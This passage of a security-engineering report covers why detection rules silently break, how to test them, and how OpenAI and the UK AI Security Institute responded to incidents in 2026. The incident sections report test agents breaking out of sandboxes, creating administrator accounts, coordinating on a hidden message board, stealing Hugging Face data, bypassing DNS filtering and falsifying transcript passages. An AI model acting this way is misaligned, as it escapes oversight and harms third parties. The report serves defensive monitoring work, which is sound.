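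In both editions, the logging and alert figures measure the first steps of effective coverage but not whether an analyst acted on an alert. If every attack that raised an alert was also logged, about 26% of logged attacks led to an alert in 2025 and 24% in 2026. Companies logged more of the attacks in 2026 but did not turn more of them into alerts.

Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs* reports that companies' defences prevented only 3% of simulated data theft attempts in 2025. Most companies would therefore have depended on an alert to learn of the theft.

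### Why agent logs change so often

Neither company reports separate figures for AI agents, but agents make several of these failures more likely, partly because their software changes frequently. For example, Anthropic withdrew Claude Code's `safety_event` and, in version 2.1.63, renamed the agent's `Task` tool to `Agent`.

The new name broke scripts in Trellis, a toolkit that supplies coding agents with instructions about a project. The scripts checked whether the tool's name was `Task`, so after the update they exited without supplying the instructions. Trellis's developers fixed the scripts by making them accept both names. A detection rule with the condition `tool_name = 'Task'` would have stopped matching for the same reason.

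An update can also change what a field means without changing its name. In one release, Anthropic excluded two built-in hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session) from the `num_hooks` and `num_success` counts in some sessions. A rule that compared either count with a fixed number could then give a different result.

New tools can also leave gaps in a rule's coverage, even when no existing field has been renamed. If one tool records its destination as `url` and a newer one records it as `endpoint`, a rule that reads only `url` will not cover the newer tool.

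Shared standards are supposed to reduce such differences, but the one for AI systems is still unsettled. The open-source project OpenTelemetry defines common formats for telemetry, which Claude Code uses to export events. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions specify field names and what the values mean. In June 2026 the project moved its conventions for generative AI into a separate repository. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), they still had the status "Development", and the repository had no official release by 21 August.

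One documented change would break a rule about outbound data. Suppose a company has not approved the AI vendor xAI and wants an alert whenever an agent sends a prompt to one of its models. Under the old conventions, a Sigma rule could contain:

```
selection:
  gen_ai.system: 'xai'
condition: selection
```

Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, as Greptime (2026) describes. The rule finds nothing in records that contain only the new field. Correcting the field name is not enough, because the value has changed too. In OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of field names and values, the old entry is `xai` and the new one is `x_ai`:

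| Rule's condition | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system: 'xai'` | Match | No match |
| `gen_ai.provider.name: 'xai'` | No match | No match |
| `gen_ai.provider.name: 'x_ai'` | No match | Match |

A secret scanner that searches prompts could fail in the same way. OpenTelemetry has removed `gen_ai.prompt` and lists no direct replacement. The message history can now appear in `gen_ai.input.messages` if someone has turned on content recording.

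Software switches to the new names at different times. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells developers of existing software to keep sending the old names by default. An administrator can replace them with the new names by setting the value `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. A rule that relies on the old names may therefore fail months after the new convention appeared, when someone changes this setting to improve a dashboard.

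A rule can also be broken from the start if it is written for new field names that the team's data doesn't use. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes teams that believe they send version 1.37 data but actually send older or non-standard fields.

Destination fields outside the AI conventions can also disappear. In version 1.42.0, OpenTelemetry made `network.peer.address` optional in two measurements of web connections. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) warns that alert queries may no longer find the field unless someone enables it.

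### Telling a healthy rule from a dead one

A rule with no alerts may be healthy or dead, meaning unable to fire. How much its silence reveals depends on how often it would normally alert. If a healthy rule raises λ alerts a month on average, and the alerts occur independently, its chance of raising none in t months is:

P(no alerts) = e^(−λt)

Suppose a share d of all rules is dead before the team looks at any alerts. The probability that a rule is dead after t silent months is then:

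P(dead | no alerts) = d / (d + (1 − d) × e^(−λt))

With CardinalOps' figure of 13% for d, one silent month gives these results:

| Alerts from a healthy rule | Chance of a silent month if healthy | Chance that the silent rule is dead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a month | 1.8% | 89% |
| 1 a month | 37% | 29% |
| 1 a year | 92% | 14% |

A month of silence is strong evidence that a rule can no longer fire if it normally raises an alert every week. For a rule that alerts once a year, a silent month raises the estimated probability of this only from 13% to 14%. Real alerts often come in clusters, so a working rule is more likely to have a silent month, and the silence is weaker evidence that the rule has failed.

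A precise exfiltration rule may go years without an alert, so a lack of alerts is almost no evidence of whether it still works. Tuning makes this harder to judge, because false alerts at least show that the rule can fire, and each exclusion removes some of them. The team therefore needs to check the data the rule reads.

### Checks on the data supply

Picus recommends checking the health of log sources as well as the rules, according to SecurityBrief US. The simplest check is an alarm that goes off when a source sends no records for longer than usual. It would catch an expired password or a setting someone has switched off.

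The time limit is harder to choose for agents, because a developer's laptop may send nothing overnight or during a holiday. The operating system's process records can help. If they show that the agent is running but no agent events arrive, the team has a reason to investigate after minutes rather than days.

This alarm would not have caught the renamed destination field, because the agent still logged 1,210 requests on Wednesday. For that, the team has to check that the fields a rule requires are present. The following query counts all web requests and those with a destination, separately for each version of the agent:

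```
SELECT client_version,
       COUNT(*) AS requests,
       COUNT(dest_host) AS with_destination
FROM agent_events
WHERE tool = 'web_request'
GROUP BY client_version
```

On Tuesday it would return:

| Version | Requests | With destination |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 590 | 590 |
| 1.9 | 590 | 0 |

The team could find the fault before the update reached the other 20 machines. Grouping by version matters most when many products share a table. If the agent produced only 2% of the records, losing the destination field from those records would lower the overall share of complete records by at most two percentage points, which could be mistaken for normal variation.

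A check for empty fields would miss the change from `xai` to `x_ai`, since the field still contains a value. A team can keep a list of expected values for important fields and raise an alarm when an unlisted value appears. This works for a field with a dozen AI vendors, but not for destination domains, where new values are normal. The rule's logic may be wrong even when the fields and values are right, so the team also needs an end-to-end test.

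Versioned log formats can reveal a change before it affects a rule. Each record carries the version number of its format, and each rule lists the formats its author has tested. When a record arrives in an unlisted format, the system raises an alarm. Wang similarly recommends fixing the version of OpenTelemetry's AI fields in use and testing the fields that the software actually sends.

OpenTelemetry has accepted a new schema format that would let software look up the complete list of fields for a given version and validate records against it. Teams can't rely on such a list for the AI conventions until those conventions have an official release.

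Until then, a team can translate different field names into one set before the rules run, so that it can correct a name in one place instead of editing every rule. Datadog reports that the OpenTelemetry Collector, which receives and forwards telemetry, gained a component in May 2026 that does this translation for two other naming systems.

However, a mistake in the translation would affect every rule that depends on it. In the same month, the Collector's filter and transform components began to ignore processing errors by default, so a record can pass through without the field that a failed step should have filled in. A team that translates fields this way should therefore run its field checks on the translated records, because its rules run on those records.

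## OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute in 2026: which alerts fired and when

Checking that a rule still receives its data keeps it able to fire, but effective coverage also depends on how people respond to the alert. Organisations rarely publish how they respond. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each described an incident in which agents under test acted outside their limits, and both gave dates for the alerts.

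### Alerts in OpenAI's research environment

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block such work, in isolated environments with no direct internet access. The agents could install software through an internal package service, which could reach the internet. They misused this service to exchange messages and make outside connections.

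| Date (UTC) | Alert or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | No wider response |
| 27 June | Alert on a port sweep | Staff investigate and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Alert after the package service fails | Staff take the service offline and rebuild it; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents take data from Hugging Face | None; OpenAI lists no alert |
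| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alert on unusual identity-related calls | Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among preserved files | The two companies connect their investigations |

Hugging Face's systems first returned confidential data to an agent at 04:38 on 11 July. The alert that led to the discovery of the breach came more than eight days later and concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes those attacks as separate from the events that led to the breach at Hugging Face.

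People made the link by comparing evidence. By the time OpenAI reported the credentials, Hugging Face had replaced two of them and had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

### Alerts whose meaning staff missed

A port sweep tries many network ports to see which services respond. The sweep was logged, parsed and matched, and an alert fired on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop.

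OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The alert may have looked like a benign trigger, because agents in a test of hacking skills can be expected to look for open ports. That explanation doesn't cover the package service, which supplied software and was not a target. A team that counted reviewed alerts would still record this one as handled.

The late May sighting came about a month before this alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two groups at OpenAI had therefore seen the message board by the end of June, but the people leading the response on 5 July did not know that it existed or why it mattered, as OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, which OpenAI changes to "should have" in the blog post.

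The alert of 5 July came after the agents used the package service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI doesn't specify what condition set off the alert, but according to its timeline, responders noticed the unusual activity while restoring the service. They found an unauthorised user account and changes that only an administrator could have made. The agents had held administrator access for nine days, and no earlier alert had led anyone to recognise the intrusion.

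OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and rebuilt the service, which came back online at 01:16 on 6 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours later.

That makes the decision of 27 June harder to judge. Stopping the run would have ended its activity, but agents in later runs got out even after a complete rebuild. An earlier stop would probably have prevented the theft only if staff had also kept the tests suspended until they understood why agents were trying to get out.

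### Events without an alert

OpenAI reports no alert for other events that should have been easier to recognise. On 26 June, agents created two administrator accounts on the package service within ten minutes. To catch this, OpenAI would have needed a rule like Splunk's for new administrator accounts, written for the package service, and the records to run it on. By the early hours of 20 July, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

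On 6 July, the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. The first successful connection came 35 hours later, so an alert on the rejected attempts could have given staff more than a day's warning. But a package service also rejects faulty requests during ordinary work, and a team would have to measure how often that happens before setting the alert to page anyone.

The theft was difficult to detect from OpenAI's side because some of the data exfiltrated from Hugging Face arrived at OpenAI as a download. On 12 July, agents fetched a private 731 MB file through the package service, whose purpose is to download files. A rule on outbound volume would have counted the small requests but not the large responses.

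Agents sent the package service's signing key, which can be used to create valid access tokens, to a site outside OpenAI. A key is far too small to trigger a volume limit, so a traffic rule would have had to check the destination. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, so its systems may have had ordinary reasons to connect there. A rule that allowlisted Hugging Face would have missed data sent there, as it would for any approved service.

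| Event | Logged | Parsed | Matched | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New administrator accounts, 26 June | Some record existed | Unknown | No alert reported | No |
| Port sweep, 27 June | Yes | Yes | Yes | Investigated, but the run continued |
| Outage, 5 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but tests resumed before staff understood the wider problem |
| Theft, 11–13 July | Some record existed | Unknown | No alert reported | No |
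| Identity-related calls, 19 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after five and a half hours |

The two entries for "some record existed" are based on OpenAI's timeline, which dates these events to the minute. OpenAI doesn't report whether its monitoring tools received those records at the time, so the cause could be a missing rule or a log source that nobody had connected. A new rule would fix only the first problem. Neither fix would have changed the decision of 27 June, when staff had the alert and the facts.

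The remaining problem on 19 July was the slow response. The alert fired at 12:03, and the first attempts to stop the runs came at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and took control of the machine running the package service. The alert listed roles associated with that service, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI doesn't break down the five and a half hours, so it is unclear how much of the delay was spent making that connection.

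### The UK AI Security Institute's alert

AISI's incident began a few days later, during a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times in simulated networks with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, across 10 runs, in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations.

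The evaluation started on 25 July, according to OpenAI (2026). One of OpenAI's models carried out two of the 19 actions. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

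All four conditions held for the transfer that raised the alert, and the response was much faster than OpenAI's on 19 July. But the hour is measured from detection, and the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, so agents had been acting outside their limits for two to three and a half days before anyone noticed.

AISI attributes part of the delay to its general monitoring, which detected the traffic "after the fact". The institute had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation. The agents were allowed to use the internet, so a connection to the code-hosting site GitHub was unremarkable, even when an agent used it to send harmful code to a maintainer. Tor traffic stood out because it is uncommon.

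The alert came from one run. AISI found the others by searching all 122 transcripts with automated tools and having experts read them. Its traffic monitoring therefore had low recall for the 19 actions, but a single alert was enough to start the search. This worked because AISI had kept the transcripts and because staff stopped everything before they knew how far the problem extended.

AISI also had an easier task than OpenAI. Its alert pointed to a particular test system, while OpenAI's pointed to a service that many workloads shared. AISI had 122 runs to review. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The hour AISI took is therefore weak evidence that it has the better response team, but it shows that responders can stop an evaluation quickly when an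 alert leads directly to the agent responsible.

AISI is adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during an evaluation. It will also require justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's announced changes address both the missing alerts and the decisions that followed the ones it received:

| Problem in the incident | Announced change |
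|---|---|
| Agents sent and fetched data through a permitted service | Intrusion, exfiltration and volume detection on approved connections |
| Rejected attempts to get out raised no reported alert | Several independent controls that alert on attempted as well as successful circumvention |
| Administrator access went unnoticed for nine days | A common baseline of records on identity, network and administrative activity, and more sensors on individual machines |
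| OpenAI learned of gaps from real events | Tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alert when touched, and automated probes that test the controls |
| Staff investigated an alert but let the run continue | Paging rules and tools for halting a whole class of evaluations |
| The sighting in May did not reach the leaders of the July response | A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and clearer authority to stop a run |

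Detection on approved connections is the most direct response to the theft, because the agents used a service that OpenAI had to leave open. OpenAI gives no thresholds, recall or false-positive rate for it. Volume detection could have flagged the 731 MB file only if it also counted incoming data, and it would still have missed the signing key. Several of the other measures were unfinished when the report appeared.

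The paging rules apply to reasoning monitors, which check the text a model writes while working on a task, along with its tool calls. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

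Under the new rule, a severe alert pauses the run unless someone can show that the alert is wrong, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If both time limits were met, the pause would come within about an hour.

The response depends largely on what staff count as a false positive. If responders are allowed to dismiss benign triggers, they could reach the same decision as before in less than 30 minutes. The list of behaviours that require escalation should help, because it would include unauthorised coordination between agents regardless of what the test was meant to measure.

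### Would a reasoning monitor have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that if its current reasoning monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is a retrospective assessment by OpenAI of its own product.

The timing is plausible. Hugging Face's systems first disclosed data at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have had to arrive before 04:38 on 10 July. Agents had reached the internet more than 52 hours before that deadline and had written the first message on the new message board more than 36 hours before it.

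Independent findings support this part of the claim. Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The first message appeared on the main board on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and exchanged over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

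The agents' reasoning was often explicit. One wrote, "We've found other agents!" Others recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A monitor that could read this text had clear evidence well before the theft.

Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that OpenAI's monitor would have flagged it. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their scope did not include checking its claims or the planned remediation. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified passages, though OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

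The larger weakness is hindsight, because OpenAI deliberately improved the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred when it reviewed the incident. High recall on the same incident is therefore unsurprising. Gorijala's secret scanner similarly did well on credentials that had shaped its rules. A fair test would use behaviour that the developers had not seen.

OpenAI also reports no false-positive rate, and the July runs would flatter the monitor's precision because so many agents misbehaved at once. Suppose it reviews 20,000 runs with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. These numbers are invented, apart from the 1,200 participants:

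| | July evaluation | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with harmful behaviour | 1,200 | 5 |
| Correct alerts | 1,080 | 4 or 5 |
| False alerts | 188 | 200 |
| Precision | 85% | About 2% |

Staff used to the ordinary weeks might not have taken the first page in July seriously.

Even a correct page might not have stopped the runs. The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the theft, much earlier than the page OpenAI describes, and staff traced it to the right evaluation, but the theft still happened. The present monitor would probably have raised an alert in time, but whether that would have prevented the theft depends on the new rules for pausing a run.

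Before the incident, OpenAI's reasoning monitors already covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI and the outside investigators could read the agents' reasoning afterwards, but no monitor checked it at the time. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident.

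### The DNS incident of 20 September

On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published these rules, another agent got past its network restrictions. According to OpenAI's account, described in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent was in a training run that was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it reached an outside chatbot through a gap in DNS filtering. After a test question succeeded, it sent 18 more.

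This time an alert reached a person. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff became unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI allows 30 minutes for its most severe alerts, which may include this one. The total delay also includes the time before the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

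The event was logged, parsed and matched, so the failure again came at the last condition. The automatic stop may even have made the decision harder for staff, who could take a run that was still going as one that was allowed to continue. To find this fault, the team would have had to test whether an alert actually ends a run, as well as whether the alert fires.

Earlier, the agent's requests to search engines had failed, and a web proxy had blocked its direct request to the chatbot. As with the three rejected attempts on 6 July, an alert on blocked requests could have fired before the first successful connection. But agents that search the web make many failed requests, so such a rule would need a narrow condition, such as repeated attempts to reach the live internet from a run that should have no access to it.

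OpenAI had assumed in its safety case, its argument that the run was safe, that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to reach the internet. It has since added blocking controls at two independent layers. It also paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it could complete further tests and confirm that the gap was closed.

The day and hour may also have affected response times. The incident and the alerts of 5 and 19 July all fell on Sundays, and the port-sweep alert came on a Saturday. The 19 July alert arrived just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. AISI's alert came on a Tuesday morning, when its evaluation team could start reading transcripts within minutes. OpenAI doesn't attribute any of its delays to staffing, and a handful of dates can't establish a pattern, but the morning peak in Yang and colleagues'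 data also suggests that timing matters.

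## Testing rules continuously with staged events and planted credentials

OpenAI found out during a real incident that its automatic stop didn't work. A security team can look for such faults earlier by staging a harmless version of the event. Companies that publish detection rules do this routinely, because one faulty rule can reach all their customers. Splunk and Elastic describe their tests publicly, but most of these tests check only whether a rule matches the right records, which is one part of effective coverage.

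### One Splunk rule from proposal to retest

Splunk's rule *High Volume of Bytes Out to Url* adds up the bytes each machine sends to each web address in two-minute periods and matches when a total exceeds 1.07 billion, or about 1 GB. It would never catch an upload as small as the payment key, but its test record is public.

**Proposal and syntax check.** *Developing ESCU Content*, an older guide for contributors to Splunk's rule collection, tells them to copy an existing rule, edit it and run a program that checks whether the file is valid. This check can't show whether the rule would detect an upload. Elastic's *Internals of the detection-rules Repo and How it is Used Internally* describes a stricter check, which compares every rule with lists of the fields that each version of Elastic's products and data sources provides. If the lists are up to date, a rule that reads a field missing from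 a supported version fails the check before release.

**Replay of recorded data.** On 21 February 2023, Splunk simulated a large upload in its test environment and saved the web server's log, which is available in its *Web Upload Nginx*. The test loads this log into Splunk and runs the rule's search on it. The rule currently passes.

Splunk used to repeat the whole simulated attack for every test, which took about 30 minutes per rule. Its *CI/CD Detection Engineering* series reports that tests of proposed changes piled up until the system was unusable. Replaying saved logs cut the time to a few minutes. With ten test machines in parallel, Splunk could check 619 rules in under 50 minutes, and 95% of its rules passed at the time.

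These tests also showed that some rules failed because of changes in other software. Splunk relies on more than a dozen add-ons to process the logs, and several had changed their output format in recent versions. Splunk corrected the rules and began to publish the software versions it had tested. Replay can catch changes in the add-ons because the saved log goes through their current versions, but it can't catch a change in the web server's own log because the recording keeps its February 2023 format. Likewise, a rule tested on a recording from version 1.8 of the invented coding agent would keep passing after version 1.9 had renamed `dest_host`.

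**Comparison with harmless data.** The tests listed for the upload rule use only the simulated upload, so they can't measure how often the rule would fire on backups. Splunk leaves customers to adjust the threshold and exclude their own applications. Elastic's *Validate and test rules* advises teams to check that a rule produces a manageable number of alerts and few false positives before they enable it. A team could run the rule over the past month of its own records and save typical harmless events as permanent tests. *Testing*, part of the documentation for the monitoring product Panther, describes saved events that are each marked with whether they should raise an alert.

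Splunk delivers the rule switched off, so a company that installs the collection nominally covers the technique but doesn't detect it until it enables the rule. Once enabled, the rule runs every hour and searches the records from 70 to 10 minutes earlier. A match therefore appears between 10 and 70 minutes after the upload, and a tester who waits only half an hour may wrongly record a miss. The match adds 20 points to the machine's risk score but doesn't by itself create a finding for analysts, so the rule can work correctly without anyone responding.

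Splunk tests its detection rules every night as well as on proposed changes. If any rules fail, the system lists them, and a developer can rerun them on their own computer to find the cause.

Other rules for outbound traffic are less well tested. The page for Splunk's *Email servers sending high volume traffic to hosts* lists two failing tests and no dataset. A 2018 rule by Valdez of Splunk, for unusually large network control messages, carried a warning that the team had been unable to test it or produce data for it. Splunk eventually replaced that rule with one it tests on recorded data.

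### What Elastic measures

Elastic (2025) published the measures its rule team used between October 2023 and October 2024. They include:

| Measure | Goal or threshold |
|---|---|
| Malware samples that the endpoint product detects | At least 99% |
| Endpoint rules with a staged test | 100% |
| Computers with an endpoint alert | Under 1% |
| Variation in a rule's alerts, relative to their average | Review the rule below 0.2 |
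| Release cycle for new and changed rules | 14 days |

Elastic processes more than 500 malware samples a day and investigates any that its product misses. The 99% goal applies to all the product's layers together, including malware signatures and memory checks, so it isn't the recall of any single detection rule. Elastic reports no separate figure for exfiltration.

Each staged test is a script that either runs a known malware sample or imitates an attacker's behaviour. Anyone who writes a new endpoint rule has to write a script with it, and Elastic reruns the scripts after tuning a rule or changing the product. The 100% goal doesn't apply to SIEM rules, including those that detect agents connecting to unusual domains.

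The goal for the share of computers with alerts limits disruption to customers, because endpoint rules can stop programs as well as report them. Elastic says the share stayed well below 1% every month on every operating system, but 17 of the 39 monthly values in its own chart are above 1%, and the highest is 1.93%. The chart covers only behaviour alerts, and including other kinds of endpoint alert could not lower these values.

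To find noisy rules, Elastic divides the standard deviation of a rule's alert counts across customers by their average. Suppose five customers each get about 100 alerts a month from one rule. The ratio is close to 0, and Elastic would suspect a common harmless program of triggering the rule. If four customers get none and the fifth gets 500, the average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 200 and the ratio is 2. Elastic considers this pattern more typical of real attacks, which affect customers irregularly.

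Elastic applied the measure to a rule that detects internet connections by programs that a company has not seen before. In December 2023, the original version averaged 4,660 alerts, while version 5, released the month before, averaged 298. Version 5 had a ratio of 5.62, so Elastic decided it needed no further tuning.

The ratio is useful for choosing which rules to examine first, but it is weak evidence that the alerts were correct. The fifth customer in the example could just as easily have installed a new coding agent. Elastic does not report checking those 298 alerts against confirmed attacks.

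### What four kinds of test can prove

The tests differ mainly in where the artificial event enters the monitoring system. Anything before that point goes untested.

| Method | Logged | Parsed | Matched | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on a saved event | No | No | Yes | No |
| Replay of raw logs | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the alert reaches analysts |
| Staged transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the alert reaches analysts |
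| Planted credential | Only its use | Only the record of its use | Only its own rule | Yes, when someone responds |

A test on a saved event gives the rule a record whose fields are already filled in. Each test takes seconds, so a team can run thousands after every edit. These tests are the best way to check exclusions, because the team can save one event that the exclusion should cover and several similar ones that it should not.

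Replay starts with raw logs, so it also tests parsing. In *TOTAL-REPLAY*, Contreras describes a Splunk tool that selects recordings by rule name, ATT&CK technique or type of threat. A team can send the logs to a test system or, as Splunk suggests for its public recordings, to the company's production SIEM. Only the production SIEM has the company's own exclusions and field settings.

GitLab (2026) objects that replay skips log collection, one of the steps most likely to fail. Its security team therefore performs the suspicious action itself, for example by resetting an administrator's password in a staging environment, a copy of the service for trying out changes. Every week, a program schedules the tests at random times. Before each test, the program registers the alerts that the test should trigger, and afterwards it checks that they arrived. If an alert is missing, the team gets a message.

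GitLab recognises a test alert by its time, the account or address involved, and the rule that fired. It then keeps the alert from reaching the incident response team as a real case. This saves work, but the weekly tests therefore don't measure whether an analyst would respond. They also depend on the staging environment sending the same logs as the live service.

For exfiltration, the equivalent is a staged transfer of harmless data. Atomic Red Team is an open library of such tests, which *CTI-REALM* (2026) describes as small, portable and mapped to ATT&CK. In one test, listed under *T1048.003*, a script reads the program file of Notepad, the Windows text editor, and sends it in a web request. The default destination is `127.0.0.1`, the address a computer uses for itself. This makes the test safe, but a sensor elsewhere on the network can't record the transfer because nothing leaves the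 machine. To test a rule on outbound traffic, the team has to enter the address of another host it owns.

Even a small number of live tests can uncover faults. SCYTHE, which sells software for simulating attacks, describes a team that tested 57 rules it had assumed were working and found 7 broken. That 12% is close to CardinalOps' estimate of 13% for 2025, but it comes from only one team, and SCYTHE has a commercial interest in such findings.

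A planted credential is a fake secret placed where nobody should use it. If someone tries to log in with it, the service receiving the attempt raises an alert, which can work even if every outbound-traffic rule has failed. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that the alert can still work after the data has left the company. If each machine holds a different credential, the alert also identifies which machine the credential came from.

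*PHANTOM* treats any contact with a planted credential as an unambiguous violation. This is too strong for coding agents, because an agent looking for a setting may harmlessly open every configuration file in a project, including the one with the planted key. Using the key is much stronger evidence of a violation, although an agent trying to repair a failed login might try any key it finds. The team can reduce these false alarms by keeping planted keys out of folders that agents need for their tasks. The keys should also resemble the company's real ones, because generic fakes are easier to recognise.

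If a planted credential triggers no alert, the team learns little about recall, because nobody may have taken the credential, or somebody may have taken it and never used it. The team should occasionally use each planted credential on purpose to make sure the alert works.

### A staged test for a coding agent

A test of detection rules for a coding agent has to run the agent, because the rules rely partly on records of its tool calls and child processes. Suppose a team wants to test a rule that reports payment keys sent anywhere except to the payment service or an approved address. The team runs a test agent with the same software and settings as the developers' agents, on a machine that contains no real secrets or customer data. Managers have authorised the test, and one person on duty knows about it and can stop it.

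For each trial, the team creates a new fake key in the `pay_live_` format and places it in a configuration file. The agent gets an ordinary task plus an explicit instruction to send the file to a host that the team owns. That host records whether the key arrived. The team needs this record because the agent may refuse or use the wrong address, and such a trial cannot show whether the rule works. If a control blocks the transfer, the team records this separately from a missed alert.

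If the company's scanner checks keys with the issuer and ignores those that don't work, it will ignore a fake key. The team then needs a valid key from the issuer's test system that gives no access to money or data.

The team varies four things:

- **Task:** repairing a payment program, writing a test report or updating documentation.
- **Tool:** a shell command or the agent's own upload tool.
- **Agent version:** the current one or the next one.
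- **Destination:** a new domain, or the team's storage at a cloud provider whose whole domain is on the allowlist.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The results below are invented:

| Condition | Trials that met it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Key arrived at the team's host | 24 | – |
| Logged | 24 | – |
| Parsed | 18 | All six trials with the upload tool in the next version lacked a destination |
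| Matched | 9 | The other nine keys went to the allowlisted domain |
| Acted on | 8 | One alert waited until the next morning |

Effective coverage is 8/24, or 33%. A missing field in the next version's upload records and an overly broad allowlist entry caused all 15 trials without an alert. The team would not have found either fault if it had tested only shell commands to a new domain. Repairing only the field would add three alerts, because the other three of the six affected keys went to the allowlisted domain.

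To fill in the last row, the team has to send analysts some test alerts that are not labelled as tests. If it registers the expected alerts, as GitLab does, it can still identify them afterwards and tell the analyst after the response. A test should also check that the alert leads to its intended result, such as a stopped run. OpenAI's planned probes of its own controls have a similar purpose.

Each trial also needs a harmless version that differs only in what makes the transfer wrong. In one such version, the agent sends the same key to the payment service's test address. In another, it sends the same file to the new domain after replacing the key with the word "example". The rule should not fire on either. If it fires on the second, it is probably reacting to the new domain and would fire on many ordinary uploads.

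MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK, includes harmless activity in its tests of security products. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes a round with 11 vendors in which one test consisted entirely of harmless actions, and three vendors' products blocked some of them. MITRE dropped a different test because legitimate changes by administrators were too hard to distinguish from malicious ones. A company that has the same problem with its twins needs another record, such as the developer's request.

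### How many trials are enough

A rule that passes every trial may still miss some events. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

| Trials without a miss | Upper limit of the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
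| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For larger numbers, 3/n is a good approximation. A single miss raises the limit considerably: with one miss in 20 trials, it is 21.6%.

The trials have to be independent, and repeated runs of one script usually are not. Elastic, for example, reports that one rule caught all 33 of its attempts to exploit a flaw in printing software. For 33 independent trials, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 8.7%, but these attempts all used the same flaw, so they provide little evidence of how the rule would handle other attacks.

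Suppose the coding agent team runs 10 scenarios 30 times each. If each scenario either always raises an alert or never does, the 300 trials count as only 10 observations. Even if every trial raises an alert, the upper limit on the miss rate for new scenarios of the same kind is 26%. Mishra's test of secret scanners had the same weakness. The team would learn more from adding scenarios than from repeating the same ones.

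Harmless twins are needed in even larger numbers. If 299 of them raise no alert, the false-positive rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alerts a day for a company whose agents perform a million actions a day. In the earlier example, half the alerts would be correct at a false-positive rate of nine in a million. Confirming a rate that low would take about 333,000 harmless trials without an alert. The team can use twins to learn why a rule fires wrongly, but should use ordinary traffic to estimate how often it does.

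### How often to test

A rule that passed 299 trials last month may have broken since. If the team tests every T days and each test reveals the break with probability p, the break remains undiscovered on average for:

T × (1/p − 1/2) days

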